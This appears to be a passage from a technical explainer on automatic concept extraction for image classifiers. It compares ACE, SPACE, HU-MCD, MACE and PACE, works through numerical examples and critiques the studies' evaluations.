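The clusters are clearly coherent, although step 6 helps by removing the segments that fit worst. But these tests measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also tested the network on 1,000 validation photographs from the same 100 classes. They segmented each photograph, matched every segment to its nearest concept, and added or removed concepts in order of importance. Adding just the top five concepts restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. For comparison, they also added and removed concepts in random or reverse order. This comparison matters because removing any part of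 a photograph can disturb a CNN.

They also scattered examples of a class's four most important concepts at random over a blank image. In 20 classes, including zebra, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. In more than half of the classes, it classified over 40% correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. For these classes, the network can often identify the class from the pieces without their usual arrangement.

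### What cropping does to the activations

ACE takes its examples from photographs the network trained on, which avoids the differences in appearance that an outside collection could introduce. It also isn't limited to concepts on a fixed list of labels. Cutting up the images can also separate concepts that occur together, because a segment of zebra skin need not contain any grass.

The drawback is that the network never trained on segments shown alone on a grey background. If a photograph were divided into 80 equal squares, each would be about a ninth as wide as the photograph and would have to be enlarged about nine times in each direction to fill the input. Ghorbani and colleagues resized segments without preserving their proportions, and noted that their similarity measure works best for networks that tolerate changes in scale and shape.

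The fill colour is another problem. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists it as a weakness of ACE, and experiments on hiding parts of images show that its effect can be large. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, blacked out parts of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 often misclassified a prairie grouse as a black grouse. The outline of the hidden area can also reveal the class, as when a grey patch is shaped like sunglasses. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out 50 superpixels significantly affected ResNets, even though the images had more than 130. ACE hides much more of the image, leaving only one segment visible.

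Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, tested CONE-SHAP, a descendant of ACE that also passes separate segments through the network. They trained a simple classifier to predict an image's class from its extracted concepts. On STL10, which has ten classes, the classifier reached 10.4% accuracy with CONE-SHAP's concepts, close to random guessing, while the network itself reached 87.6%. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that the cropped inputs may be the cause, but they didn't test this in isolation. CRAFT also learns from enlarged crops, though its crops are rectangular and have no fill, and the classifier reached 88.6% with its concepts. Enlargement alone is therefore unlikely to explain CONE-SHAP's low accuracy.

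### The comparison images in TCAV

ACE does not require labelled concept images, but TCAV still needs random images to compare the segments with. These can come from the training set, as Wenkmann and Garreau assume, so no outside collection is needed. However, the random images in ACE are whole photographs, while the segments are padded with grey. A linear classifier can therefore separate the two by the padding, whatever the segments show.

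Suppose a network detects cracks in concrete, and one layer has two features, the first responding to cracks and the second to flat grey areas. Segments with cracks, padded with grey, average (1, 3) on these features, and whole random photographs average (0, 0). The difference of means is (1, 3), which points mostly towards grey. If cracks raise the "cracked" score and flat grey lowers it equally, the gradient is (1, −1), so the effect along the vector is 1 − 3 = −2 and the TCAV score is 0. If the photographs were replaced by random segments with the same padding, which average (0, 3), the vector would be (1, 0), its effect +1 and the TCAV score 1.

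### SPACE: keeping the original scale

In factory inspection, a small hole may be normal and a large one a defect, so enlarging a segment can change its meaning. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) modifies ACE for such cases. SPACE cuts each image into a grid of squares and keeps the 10% that are most important for the class according to a heatmap. It then fills the network's input with copies of one square at its original size. The random images come from other classes and go through the same cutting and tiling, which removes the mismatch in the comparison set.

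SPACE also changes the clustering. It compresses the activations to 30 numbers and then uses OPTICS, an algorithm that finds dense groups of any shape and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared the methods on a network that recognised cracked concrete with 99.9% accuracy. In each of two runs, SPACE found a single concept, cracks, with a TCAV score of 1. ACE found many concepts in three runs, and most of those that showed cracks scored close to 0. Taken literally, these low scores would mean that a crack is evidence against the class "cracked". The toy calculation produces the same kind of error, but the paper attributes ACE's error to the segmentation, padding and resizing together. Superpixels also follow edges, so they can separate a crack from the concrete around it.

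In a broader comparison, Posada-Moreno and colleagues inspected the extracted concepts and counted how many showed the defect that defines the class. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of such concepts across three network designs and several patch sizes, with each share averaged over ten training runs.

| Defect | ACE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks in concrete | 0.14–0.83 | 0.86–1.00 |
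| Colour marks on metal nuts | 0.02–0.37 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Colour marks on leather | 0.00–0.15 | 0.13–1.00 |

Some of this lead comes from SPACE finding very few concepts. On the metal nuts, ACE with its standard three segmentations found 2.4 to 3.8 concepts that showed the marks per run, while SPACE found 0.7 to 1.3.

The measure also assumes that the network uses the defect, which is what an explanation should help us check. In a real casting inspection, a network looking for pinholes reached 100% accuracy on the test images. SPACE showed that it also relied on a yellow line along one edge and on letters on the back of the part. A domain expert then explained that the defective parts came from a different mould. Finding the line and the letters was the most useful discovery in the paper, but it would have lowered SPACE's score in the table.

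Tiled patches still differ from the images the network was trained on. In a six-by-six grid, the network receives 36 copies of the same crack, with a visible break at every join. Posada-Moreno and colleagues advise against using SPACE when the images already contain features that resemble those breaks, or when the squares would be smaller than the features of interest.

### HU-MCD: better segments and a mask inside the network

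Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues proposed another fix in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025). Their method, HU-MCD, segments images with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a neural network that outlines objects and their parts. They applied SAM to 400 training photographs per class and kept segments that covered at least 1% of the image. The network they explained was a ResNet-50.

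HU-MCD clusters the segments' activations so that each cluster lies close to a low-dimensional subspace, which it treats as a concept. It sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image. To score the concepts' relevance, HU-MCD adapts the scoring of MCD, an earlier method that works on feature maps of whole images. Unlike ACE's scoring, this includes a remainder for whatever the concepts leave out.

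The segments need neither resizing nor a grey fill, because HU-MCD adapts a technique called layer masking from Balasubramanian and Feizi. The image goes through the network together with a mask that marks the visible positions. At each convolutional layer:

1. Hidden positions next to the visible area take the average value of their visible neighbours. This continues outwards for the width of the filter.
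2. The layer applies its filters as usual.
3. An output position counts as visible if its filter covered at least one visible input. The next layer ignores all other positions.

The first step prevents false edges. If a plain surface with the value 5 stopped at a row of zeros, an edge-detecting filter would respond strongly to a boundary that the mask created. Replacing the zeros with the neighbours' value of 5 removes that boundary.

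The final pooling averages over visible positions only. If a segment covers 10 of 49 positions and a channel has the value 4 at each of them, ordinary pooling would give 40/49, or 0.82. Masked pooling gives 4, so a segment's small size alone doesn't weaken its features.

Grobrügge and colleagues make an exception for the first layer, letting it process the unmasked image and applying the mask afterwards, because SAM's outlines are so exact that padding around a car tyre could erase its shape. The 7 × 7 filters of a ResNet-50 therefore pick up a narrow band of the segment's surroundings. For segments larger than a quarter of the image, they shrink the mask, because a background segment would otherwise reveal the outline of the object cut out of it. They describe this as a pragmatic but flawed solution.

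Balasubramanian and Feizi's results support layer masking over grey fill. When they removed superpixels in random order, accuracy averaged over the removal process was 0.54 with layer masking, 0.42 with grey and 0.35 with black. Their ResNet-50 also stayed above 70% accuracy with up to half of the image removed in small squares. But a segment in HU-MCD may leave only 1% of the image visible, roughly 22 × 22 pixels. Good accuracy with half an image is weak evidence that the activations for such a small fragment resemble those in the full photograph.

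### The human study of HU-MCD

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD in an online study with 41 participants. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted and five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by example segments. Participants matched the region to its concept, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described these in one or two words.

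| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognised and described differently from the others | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

ACE does far worse here than in its own test, where people found the odd one out 99% of the time. The new task is harder because people must tell apart several concepts of one class in an unfamiliar photograph. With MCD, for example, people recognised half of the concepts but often couldn't distinguish them from one another.

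The study covered only ten classes and excluded anyone who scored below 20%, which may have raised all the figures slightly. HU-MCD differs from ACE in its segmenter, clustering and masking, so the comparison can't show which change helped, though Grobrügge and colleagues credit the segmenter, SAM, for the more distinct concepts.

HU-MCD, ACE and MCD were also compared on 500 validation photographs by removing and adding concepts in order of relevance. HU-MCD did better than the other two when concepts were removed. When concepts were added, it matched or outperformed MCD, while ACE was close to random.

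### Is the segmenter an outside source of concepts?

SAM was trained on a separate dataset, SA-1B, which contains more than a billion masks, according to *Vision and Language Reference Prompt into SAM for Few-shot Segmentation* (2025). But SAM doesn't output class labels, so it isn't a concept repository like Broden. HU-MCD computes every concept from the class's own photographs and the activations of the network being explained.

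However, SAM supplies boundaries, and these reflect human judgement. Grobrügge and colleagues think its segments are easy to interpret because people annotated the masks it trained on. HU-MCD relies on these segments, so it can miss a pattern that doesn't fit one, such as a colour cast over the whole photograph or the distance between two parts. Such a pattern can be missing from the candidate regions, just as it could be missing from Broden's list of labels, and at best it ends up in the unexplained remainder.

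*ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a rival method, reports that HU-MCD typically finds coarse concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky". ConceptScope's method distinguishes commercial from military aircraft, and landing from flying. A segmenter can draw the same outline around an aircraft in each case, so these distinctions would have to come from the clustering.

SLIC isn't trained on any data, but its regions don't depend on the network being explained either. Boubekki and colleagues object to both segmenters for this reason. They measured how often the best region in an image matched the box around a labelled object. On one dataset, SLIC's best region matched in 43.1% of cases. Regions from the activations of an untrained vision transformer (another type of image network) matched about as often, at 45.2%, and training the transformer on ImageNet raised this to 68.7%. Regions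 taken from activations therefore carry information about what a network has learned, which a separate segmenter can't provide.

Using the newer *SAM 3* (2025) would bring the method closer to relying on a concept repository. Users can prompt SAM 3 with words, and its training data link text to masks, including millions of noun phrases according to *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025). A user who prompted it with "ear" and "tail" would again be choosing the concepts in advance, and might have no word for the pattern the CNN uses. SAM 3 also struggles with terms from unfamiliar domains.

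### Clustering without cutting

Clustering can also work without cropping. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) passes whole training images through the trained network and applies k-means, separately for each class, to the activation vectors at individual grid positions. Each cluster centre is a prototype, a vector that represents a recurring pattern. Assigning each position in a new image to its nearest prototype produces a map of regions without a segmenter. People see image patches next to each prototype, but the network never receives these patches as input.

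Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues had already used a similar method, ECLAD, in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023). ECLAD combines activations from several layers into a description of each pixel, then clusters these descriptions.

Boubekki and Clemmensen also used the prototypes to classify images, by choosing the class whose prototypes cover the most positions. They used a ResNet-34 and five prototypes per class for STL10, and ten per class for CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. They took the activations either from the last block of layers or from the last three blocks combined. Combining the blocks gives more detailed maps.

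| Test accuracy | STL10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Prototypes from the last block | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Prototypes from the last three blocks | 77.9% | 52.8% |

The prototypes from the last block thus keep most of the information needed to tell the classes apart, but the more detailed maps lose much of it for birds. The table measures agreement with the correct labels. Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the prototypes reproduce the network's own answers.

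Using whole images avoids the grey background and the change of scale, but it doesn't isolate each part from its surroundings as cropping does. In a late layer, the activation vector at a fox's ear also depends on the fur and snow around it, because each layer combines neighbouring positions. If most foxes in the training set stand in snow, an "ear" prototype may include some snow.

K-means assigns each vector to exactly one prototype, so a position where the network responds to both the shape of an ear and the colour of its fur has to count as one or the other.

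## Training an extractor on the network's own features: MACE and PACE

K-means groups activations without using information about what the classifier later does with them. MACE (Model Agnostic Concept Extractor), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead uses a small trainable network attached to an already trained CNN. It takes in the activations for whole training photographs and learns a separate set of concepts for each class. As part of its training, MACE rebuilds some of the CNN's internal values from these concepts, with the aim that the CNN, its weights frozen, makes the same prediction from the rebuilt values as from the originals.

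This approach needs no segmenter, and one image position can count towards several concepts. It needs access to the CNN's inner layers, even though its name includes "model agnostic", a term that usually describes methods that only use a model's inputs and outputs.

The network explained in the main experiments is VGG16, an older CNN that ends in three dense layers (layers in which each output depends on every input). MACE sits between the last convolutional layer, whose feature map is x, and the first dense layer, whose output is z. For a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, x has size 14 × 14 × 512 and z has 4,096 numbers.

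### Concept maps

MACE begins by combining the channels of x into one map per concept. For concept j of class k, the value at grid position (p, q) is

c(p, q) = ReLU( Σ_d θ(d) x(p, q, d) ),

where the sum runs over the 512 channels, the weights θ belong to this concept alone, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The class heatmap of Zhou and colleagues is also a weighted sum of channels, but it takes its single set of weights from the classifier. MACE learns ten sets for each class. With ten classes, that makes 100 maps for every photograph.

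Nothing limits the extent of a map, so a concept can be as small as an ear or as large as the whole background.

### Embeddings and the triplet loss

A map of a fox's ears changes when the fox moves across the picture, although the concept stays the same. MACE therefore uses a separate dense network for each class to turn each map into an embedding e of 32 numbers. The embedding for "fox ear" should be nearly the same for every fox photograph and clearly different from the embedding for "fox muzzle".

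MACE trains for this with a triplet loss, which compares three embeddings at a time. The anchor a comes from one concept in one photograph. The positive p is the same concept in another photograph of the class, and the negative n is a different concept in the anchor's photograph. After scaling all three to length 1, the loss is

[ ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + α ]₊,

where the brackets with the plus sign mean that negative results count as zero. The loss disappears once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin α, measured in squared distance. Kumar and colleagues set α to 1.

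Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The ears in two photographs have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the muzzle in the first photograph has (0.6, 0.8). The squared distance is 0.4 between the two ears and 0.8 between the first ear and the muzzle, so the loss is 0.4 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.6. If training moves the muzzle to (0, 1), its squared distance from the first ear rises to 2 and the loss falls to zero.

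The paper uses a margin of 1 to make the embeddings of different concepts perpendicular, but this doesn't guarantee that they are. If the anchor and positive coincide, the loss is already zero when the negative is 60 degrees away.

A more serious weakness is that the loss doesn't account for absent concepts. Every fox photograph in a training batch produces an "ear" embedding, and the loss pulls these embeddings together even if the ears are out of the frame in one of the photographs. Embeddings for different concepts can also come from the same part of the image. If two maps both cover the ears but differ slightly, the dense network can exaggerate the difference. This may be why Kumar and colleagues report repeated patterns among the learned concepts in the paper's supplement. They left the repeats out of the figure that shows the concepts.

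### Relevance scores that add up

Each concept also gets a relevance score for its class. MACE multiplies the embedding by a learned set of weights w and adds up the products, so that r = wᵀe. It then adds the scores of all ten concepts and passes the total through a sigmoid function,

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)),

which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result should match the probability that the CNN gives the class. A positive score raises the estimate, and a negative one lowers it.

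To match a probability p, the total has to equal the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rather than the CNN's logit for the class. The earlier network, with logits of 10 for wolf and 9 for fox, gives fox a probability of 0.27. The fox relevances should then add up to ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1, even though the fox logit is strongly positive. A negative relevance can therefore mean that a pattern lowers the fox logit, or that it raises the wolf logit more than the fox logit.

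Kumar and colleagues describe the loss for this module as a cross-entropy between the two probabilities. But the formula in their preprint contains only half of the usual one:

L_R = −Σ f log σ(s),

where f is the CNN's probability for the class and the sum runs over the photographs. The usual formula has a second term:

−Σ [ f log σ(s) + (1 − f) log(1 − σ(s)) ].

Without that term, the loss does not penalise a high score for an absent class. Suppose the CNN gives wolf a probability of 0.02 for a photograph of a fox. A total of −3.9 reproduces this probability, and the printed formula gives a loss of 0.08. A total of 10 would put the estimate above 0.999, yet the printed formula would give a loss close to zero. The full formula would give a loss of 0.10 for the first total and 9.8 for the second. An extractor trained on the printed formula could reach a low loss by giving every class a high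 score in every photograph. MACE's reported scores for wrong classes are mostly negative, so the actual training probably used the full formula.

### Feeding the concepts back into the frozen network

The sigmoid estimate bypasses the rest of the CNN, so MACE adds an output module that goes through it. This module joins the concept embeddings into one long vector and uses a dense layer to produce z̃, an approximation of z. The CNN's own remaining layers then turn z̃ into class probabilities. Two losses measure the errors:

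L_D = ‖z − z̃‖² and L_O = KL( f(z̃) ‖ f(z) ),

where f now stands for the remaining layers and gives the full list of class probabilities. The error signal passes back through those layers but changes only MACE's weights.

The squared error, or L2 loss, can leave small errors that reverse the decision, as in copy A of the earlier example. The KL loss penalises those errors, but on its own it would leave z̃ almost unconstrained. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so matching them fixes only nine numbers, and many different vectors z̃ would give the right prediction without resembling anything the CNN computes.

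Kumar and colleagues trained one version of MACE without L_D and another without L_O, each for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). They then hid the regions that each version had marked as concepts. They report that removing either loss significantly changed how far the true class's probability fell, and conclude that both losses are necessary. The supplement's explanation of this experiment swaps the roles of L_D and L_O, so it's hard to tell which loss matters more.

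The experiment also tests the losses indirectly. A direct test would measure how often f(z̃) and f(z) predict the same class. The supplement lists accuracies of 92.7% to 96.5% for "the model" in three set-ups, but it is unclear whether this means the CNN alone or the CNN working from the rebuilt z̃.

Good agreement would show that the embeddings together contain enough information for the prediction. It wouldn't show that the "ear" embedding contains only information about ears. It also wouldn't show that the relevance scores are right, because they come from the sigmoid estimate.

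### One fox photograph from start to finish

The following example uses invented numbers, with three channels instead of 512 and two numbers per embedding instead of 32.

1. The frozen convolutional layers give the activations (4, 3, 0) at a fox's ear and (0, 1, 5) in the snow. With the weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.4), the "fox ear" map has the value 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 on the ear. In the snow the sum is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which ReLU changes to 0.
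2. The embedding network turns this map into (0.8, 0.6).
3. With relevance weights of (2, 1), the ears score 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. If the muzzle scores 1.5, the snow 0.6 and the legs −0.8, the total is 3.5 and the sigmoid gives fox a probability of 0.97.
4. The same photograph goes through the wolf concepts. If the legs score 0.4, the face −1.8 and the body −2.5, the total is −3.9 and wolf gets 0.02.
5. During training, the output module rebuilds z from the embeddings. If the CNN gives fox 0.97 from the real z but 0.90 from the copy, and we treat all other classes as one, the KL loss is 0.9 ln(0.90/0.97) + 0.1 ln(0.10/0.03) = 0.053.

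A user would see the maps and scores from steps 1 to 4. The ears top the list for fox, while the legs are the only evidence in favour of wolf.

The wolf scores correspond to the paper's most distinctive use of MACE, explaining why a CNN gives some probability to a class that isn't in the picture. In a real photograph of a fox, a lion concept that normally covers the face marked the fox's face. A dog concept that normally covers the ears and eyes marked only the ears, since the eyes were hard to see. In a photograph of a zebra, a tiger-stripe concept marked the zebra's stripes.

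These examples make sense, but others need a more generous reading. In a photograph of a horse, the ear-and-eye concept for the German shepherd class marked bulges at the front and back of the horse's body. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the bulges look like ears because of their colour.

Another possible explanation is that the triplet loss for German shepherd concepts uses only photographs of German shepherds, so it doesn't constrain what the "ear" embedding responds to on a horse. This creates a distribution gap within the method, even though all the photographs come from the training set. The relevance and output losses may also apply to other animals, but neither requires a concept to mark the same body part on each.

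### Ten animals, ten scenes and the pruning rules

For the main experiment, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG16 on ten classes from Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2), a dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Each class had about 400 photographs, and MACE learned from the same dataset. MACE's training images are therefore very similar to those used to fine-tune the CNN. They are less similar to the ImageNet images, from which the CNN probably learned many of its filters.

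Not all of the ten concepts learned for each class were meaningful. MACE discards a concept if any of these is true:

- More than five of the ten images with the highest relevance for it belong to another class.
- Its relevance is positive in more than half of all test images.
- Its map covers, on average, 95% of the image.
- Its relevance is positive in fewer than 5% of the images of its own class.

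After this pruning, MACE is trained further. The 50% limit applied to AWA2, and the paper doesn't derive any of the cut-offs from theory.

The rule about the ten highest images can remove meaningless concepts, but it favours concepts unique to one class, so it can also remove concepts the CNN uses. Suppose the CNN relies on a dark muzzle that is equally common in foxes, wolves and dogs. About two-thirds of the top images for the fox version will then show wolves or dogs, and MACE will usually discard the concept even if it matters to the fox score.

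The surviving concepts included the muzzle of the fox, the legs of the horse and the body texture of the leopard. But in most images the background had very high relevance, which could be a useful warning that an animal classifier is relying on the background, as with the pelican and water.

MACE extracted more concepts for whole heads and bodies from a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the same animals than from VGG16. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the ResNet-50's last layer represents larger structures because the network is deeper. If so, MACE's concepts depend partly on which layer a user attaches it to, and an earlier layer of the ResNet-50 might produce concepts for smaller parts.

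Pruning had a much larger effect on scenes. With ten classes from Places365 and about 5,000 photographs per class, only two or three useful concepts per class remained. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these scenes differed enough that the CNN could tell them apart using few concepts. That is possible, but they didn't test it, for example by choosing ten similar scenes. Another possible explanation is that the triplet loss assumes every photograph of a class shows every concept, while a kitchen doesn't have a fixed set of parts the way a fox does.

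### Hiding the concepts

To test faithfulness, Kumar and colleagues hid the regions marked by MACE and measured how much the CNN's probability for the predicted class fell. Hiding the ears alone barely changed the prediction, which they attribute to the CNN using other concepts instead.

This result is hard to reconcile with the relevance scores. In the invented example, removing the ears' 2.2 lowers the total from 3.5 to 1.3 and the estimated probability from 0.97 to 0.79, because nothing else in a plain sum rises to make up for the loss. The drop would be tiny if the total were large, since a fall from 8 to 5.8 only lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.997. An unchanged prediction therefore doesn't prove that the ears' score is wrong, but it does mean that a relevance score can't be read as a forecast of what happens when the concept disappears from the image.

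The main comparison therefore hid all of a class's concepts together. It turned each map into a mask by keeping the positions above a threshold, then removed every region in at least one mask. At every threshold, MACE's masks caused a larger drop than masks from several heatmap methods or from random combinations of activation maps.

Kumar and colleagues matched the methods by threshold, not by the area hidden. This could give MACE an advantage, because hiding more of an animal usually lowers the probability the CNN gives its class. If ten masks each covered 10% of a photograph and overlapped only by chance, they would hide 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of it. A single heatmap at the same threshold might hide far less. The pruning rules also let one concept cover most of the image. The test would be more convincing if every method had hidden the same number of pixels. The holes themselves can also disturb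 the CNN.

Other tests in the paper mainly show that the training worked. A concept's average relevance was higher when its class was correct than when it wasn't, and positive scores tended to be lower for classes that the CNN ranked lower. But MACE is trained to make the relevances add up to the CNN's probability, so they should follow the ranking even if it divides the total wrongly among the concepts. Embeddings of the same fox concept in ten photographs were also closer to each other than to those of four other concepts, as the triplet loss requires.

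### What people preferred

Kumar and colleagues also asked people which of five explanations best helped them understand the CNN's prediction. Each participant saw ten photographs, plus two repeats to check for consistency. The researchers excluded anyone who answered the repeats differently, which left 41 people and 410 votes.

| Method | Share of votes | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 48.29% | 198 |
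| Excitation backpropagation | 40.73% | 167 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 9.51% | 39 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.21% | 5 |
| VisCNN | 0.24% | 1 |

The other four methods produce heatmaps. Excitation backpropagation traces a prediction backwards from neuron to neuron with a probabilistic rule, and the last three use gradients.

MACE clearly beat the gradient methods, but its lead over excitation backpropagation was only 31 votes. If people liked the two equally and every vote were independent, a gap of 31 or more among the 365 votes the two methods received would occur by chance about one time in ten. Each participant cast ten votes, which are probably not independent, so the lead is even less certain. Excitation backpropagation came close without naming or separating any concepts, so participants may have valued a clear picture as much as a list of parts. The vote measured how plausible the explanations seemed to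 people and did not test whether they were faithful to the network.

### An explanation that needs explaining

Kamakshi and Krishnan, who also co-wrote the MACE paper, criticised the method in their 2023 survey. They describe MACE as an extension of ConceptSHAP, an earlier method that learns its concepts from the data and so avoids examples from a different distribution. ConceptSHAP learns one set of concepts for all classes, while MACE learns a separate set for each class. They object that both methods extract concepts with multilayer nonlinear networks, which are black boxes too. In MACE, this applies most clearly to the embedding network. A user can inspect the 512 weights behind a concept map more easily than the steps that turn the map into 32 numbers and then a score.

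Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, raise two different objections. First, MACE needs an extra loss to force its concepts apart, which could hide structure in the CNN, such as two similar patterns that the CNN treats almost alike. Second, MACE's importance scores come from an approximation of the CNN and only work inside MACE's own framework. Vielhaben and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but MACE's formulas support the second objection, since the scores come from the sigmoid estimate.

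For some networks an approximation isn't necessary. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) splits the features exactly into concept parts and a remainder. If only pooling and a linear layer follow, as they do after the last feature map of a ResNet-50, the contributions of these parts add up to the logit, apart from a constant. VGG16 has nonlinear dense layers after its last convolutional layer, so there is no such simple sum there, and MACE has to learn an approximate one.

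### PACE: autoencoders in place of a black box

PACE (Posthoc Architecture-agnostic Concept Extractor; Kamakshi, Gupta and Krishnan, 2021) is a second method from the same group. It is designed to extract image regions that matter to the prediction, with faithfulness to the CNN built into the extractor. An unrelated method for vision transformers, also called PACE (*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, 2024), fits a statistical model to a transformer's patch embeddings and attention weights.

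The CNN version is built around autoencoders. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that turns the input into another, usually smaller, representation, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from it. As *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes it, PACE has these parts:

- A one-dimensional convolutional layer compresses the CNN's features. MACE uses the same kind of layer to make its concept maps.
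- An encoder made of convolutional layers turns the compressed feature map into an embedding map.
- PACE compares the vectors in the embedding map with a set of concept vectors. High similarity means that the concept is present.
- A decoder made of transposed convolutions, which work in the opposite direction to ordinary ones, rebuilds the compressed feature map.

A classifier with K classes gets K independent autoencoders, so each class has its own concepts.

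Suppose the concept vector for "fox ear" is (0.6, 0.8), and the embedding map contains (3, 4) at one position and (4, −3) at another. The first position has a cosine similarity of 1 with the concept vector, and the second has a similarity of 0, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. A user can see from these scores which position matched the concept and how well.

The main advantage of PACE's convolutional encoder over MACE's embeddings is that it keeps a grid of vectors, each of which still corresponds to a region of the photograph. MACE turns a whole map into one vector, so the position is lost. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* gives interpretability as the reason for choosing convolutional and transposed convolutional layers. These layers make the extractor easier to follow, but the concepts still depend on the encoder's learned weights.

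Reconstruction ties the concepts to the CNN's features, but it wouldn't by itself make them relevant to a class, because an autoencoder could use most of its capacity to encode snow or grass that the classifier ignores. PACE therefore makes relevance part of the extraction objective. According to Kamakshi and Krishnan, this produces concepts that strongly shift the prediction towards their class. Like MACE, PACE also has a term that keeps the concepts different from one another.

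An extractor that favours concepts strongly supporting a class could give a one-sided explanation. It might leave out concepts that count against the class, although these also affect the class's probability. In the fox example, the legs counted against fox and the face counted against wolf.

Vielhaben and colleagues apply their objection about approximate importance scores to both MACE and PACE. Making the extractor more transparent doesn't answer this objection, because a score can come from a simple, readable calculation and still differ from the concept's effect in the CNN.

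Kamakshi and colleagues applied PACE to two CNN architectures trained on AWA2 and Imagenet-Birds. Experiments with human subjects suggested that over 72% of the extracted concepts were interpretable. Up to 28% were therefore not, a substantial share for a method meant to produce concepts people can understand. The 72% figure can't be compared with MACE's 48.29%, which is a share of votes in a contest between five methods. It also doesn't measure faithfulness, since a concept may be important to how the CNN recognises a bird even if nobody can interpret it.

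### Was PACE the first?

Kamakshi and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, PACE was the first to extract class-specific discriminative concepts automatically and post hoc, but two earlier methods make this doubtful.

ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, already fit most of the description. The remaining part is "discriminative", meaning that the concepts help to tell one class from another. PACE differs from ACE here because it includes relevance in its search for concepts, whereas ACE scores relevance only after forming its clusters.

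PACE shares that property with MACE, which Kumar and colleagues posted as a preprint in November 2020, nine months before the PACE preprint. MACE is also automatic and post hoc, and it learns a separate set of concepts for each class. It minimises all its losses together, including the relevance loss, so relevance to the class shapes the concepts during training. Its pruning rules then remove concepts that respond more to other classes.

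PACE's claim to novelty is stronger when judged by formal publication dates. It appeared at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in July 2021, and Kumar and colleagues published MACE in the sixth issue of that year's *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*. But Kamakshi and Krishnan worked on both papers, so they knew about MACE. A more defensible claim is that PACE used interpretable autoencoders to do what MACE did with a less transparent network.

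### The cost of a separate extractor for each class

MACE and PACE have to be trained before they can explain anything, so the number of image passes through the CNN grows with the number of epochs, as Posada-Moreno and colleagues point out. For VGG16 on AWA2, MACE trained for 64 epochs on roughly 4,000 photographs, or about 256,000 passes. ACE uses about 7,250 segments per class, so it would need about 72,500 passes for ten classes. Since the CNN is frozen, a user could save time by storing the feature maps and reusing them, as long as the photographs don't change between epochs.

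A harder limit is that PACE does not scale with the number of classes, as Kamakshi and Krishnan acknowledge. A classifier for all of ImageNet would need 1,000 autoencoders, one for each class.

MACE seems to have the same problem, although the survey doesn't mention it. MACE's output module apparently joins the embeddings of all classes, since the formulas give it a single set of weights. With ten classes and ten concepts each, the layer has 100 × 32 = 3,200 inputs and 4,096 outputs, or about 13 million weights. With 1,000 classes, it would need 1.3 billion, more than nine times as many as all of VGG16.

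Separate extractors also can't share concepts across classes, so each animal's extractor has to learn fur, ears and grass again. *SCE* (2024), PACE's successor, extracts concepts that several classes share and replaces the autoencoders with a form of matrix factorization to save memory.

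## Finding concepts by factorizing the network's activations

Matrix factorization approximates the activations from a class's images as the product of two small matrices. One contains the concept vectors, and the other gives the amount of each concept in each image patch. Unlike MACE and PACE, this method doesn't use trainable extractors.

### Non-negative matrix factorization

Suppose a layer has three channels, and three image patches produce the activations (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 2). These activations form a matrix A with one row per patch and one column per channel. Each row is a weighted sum of two concept vectors, (1, 0, 1) for "ear" and (0, 1, 0) for "snow".

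| Patch | Row of A | Weights (row of U) | How the concepts build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0) | 2 × (1, 0, 1) |
| Snow | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 × (0, 1, 0) |
| Ear against snow | (2, 3, 2) | (2, 3) | 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) |

In matrix form, A = UV, where the rows of V are the concept vectors. Each row of U holds one patch's weights, and each column holds one concept's weights across all the patches, so the patches with the highest values in a column can serve as example images for that concept. K-means would have to put the third patch in the ear cluster, the snow cluster or a cluster of its own.

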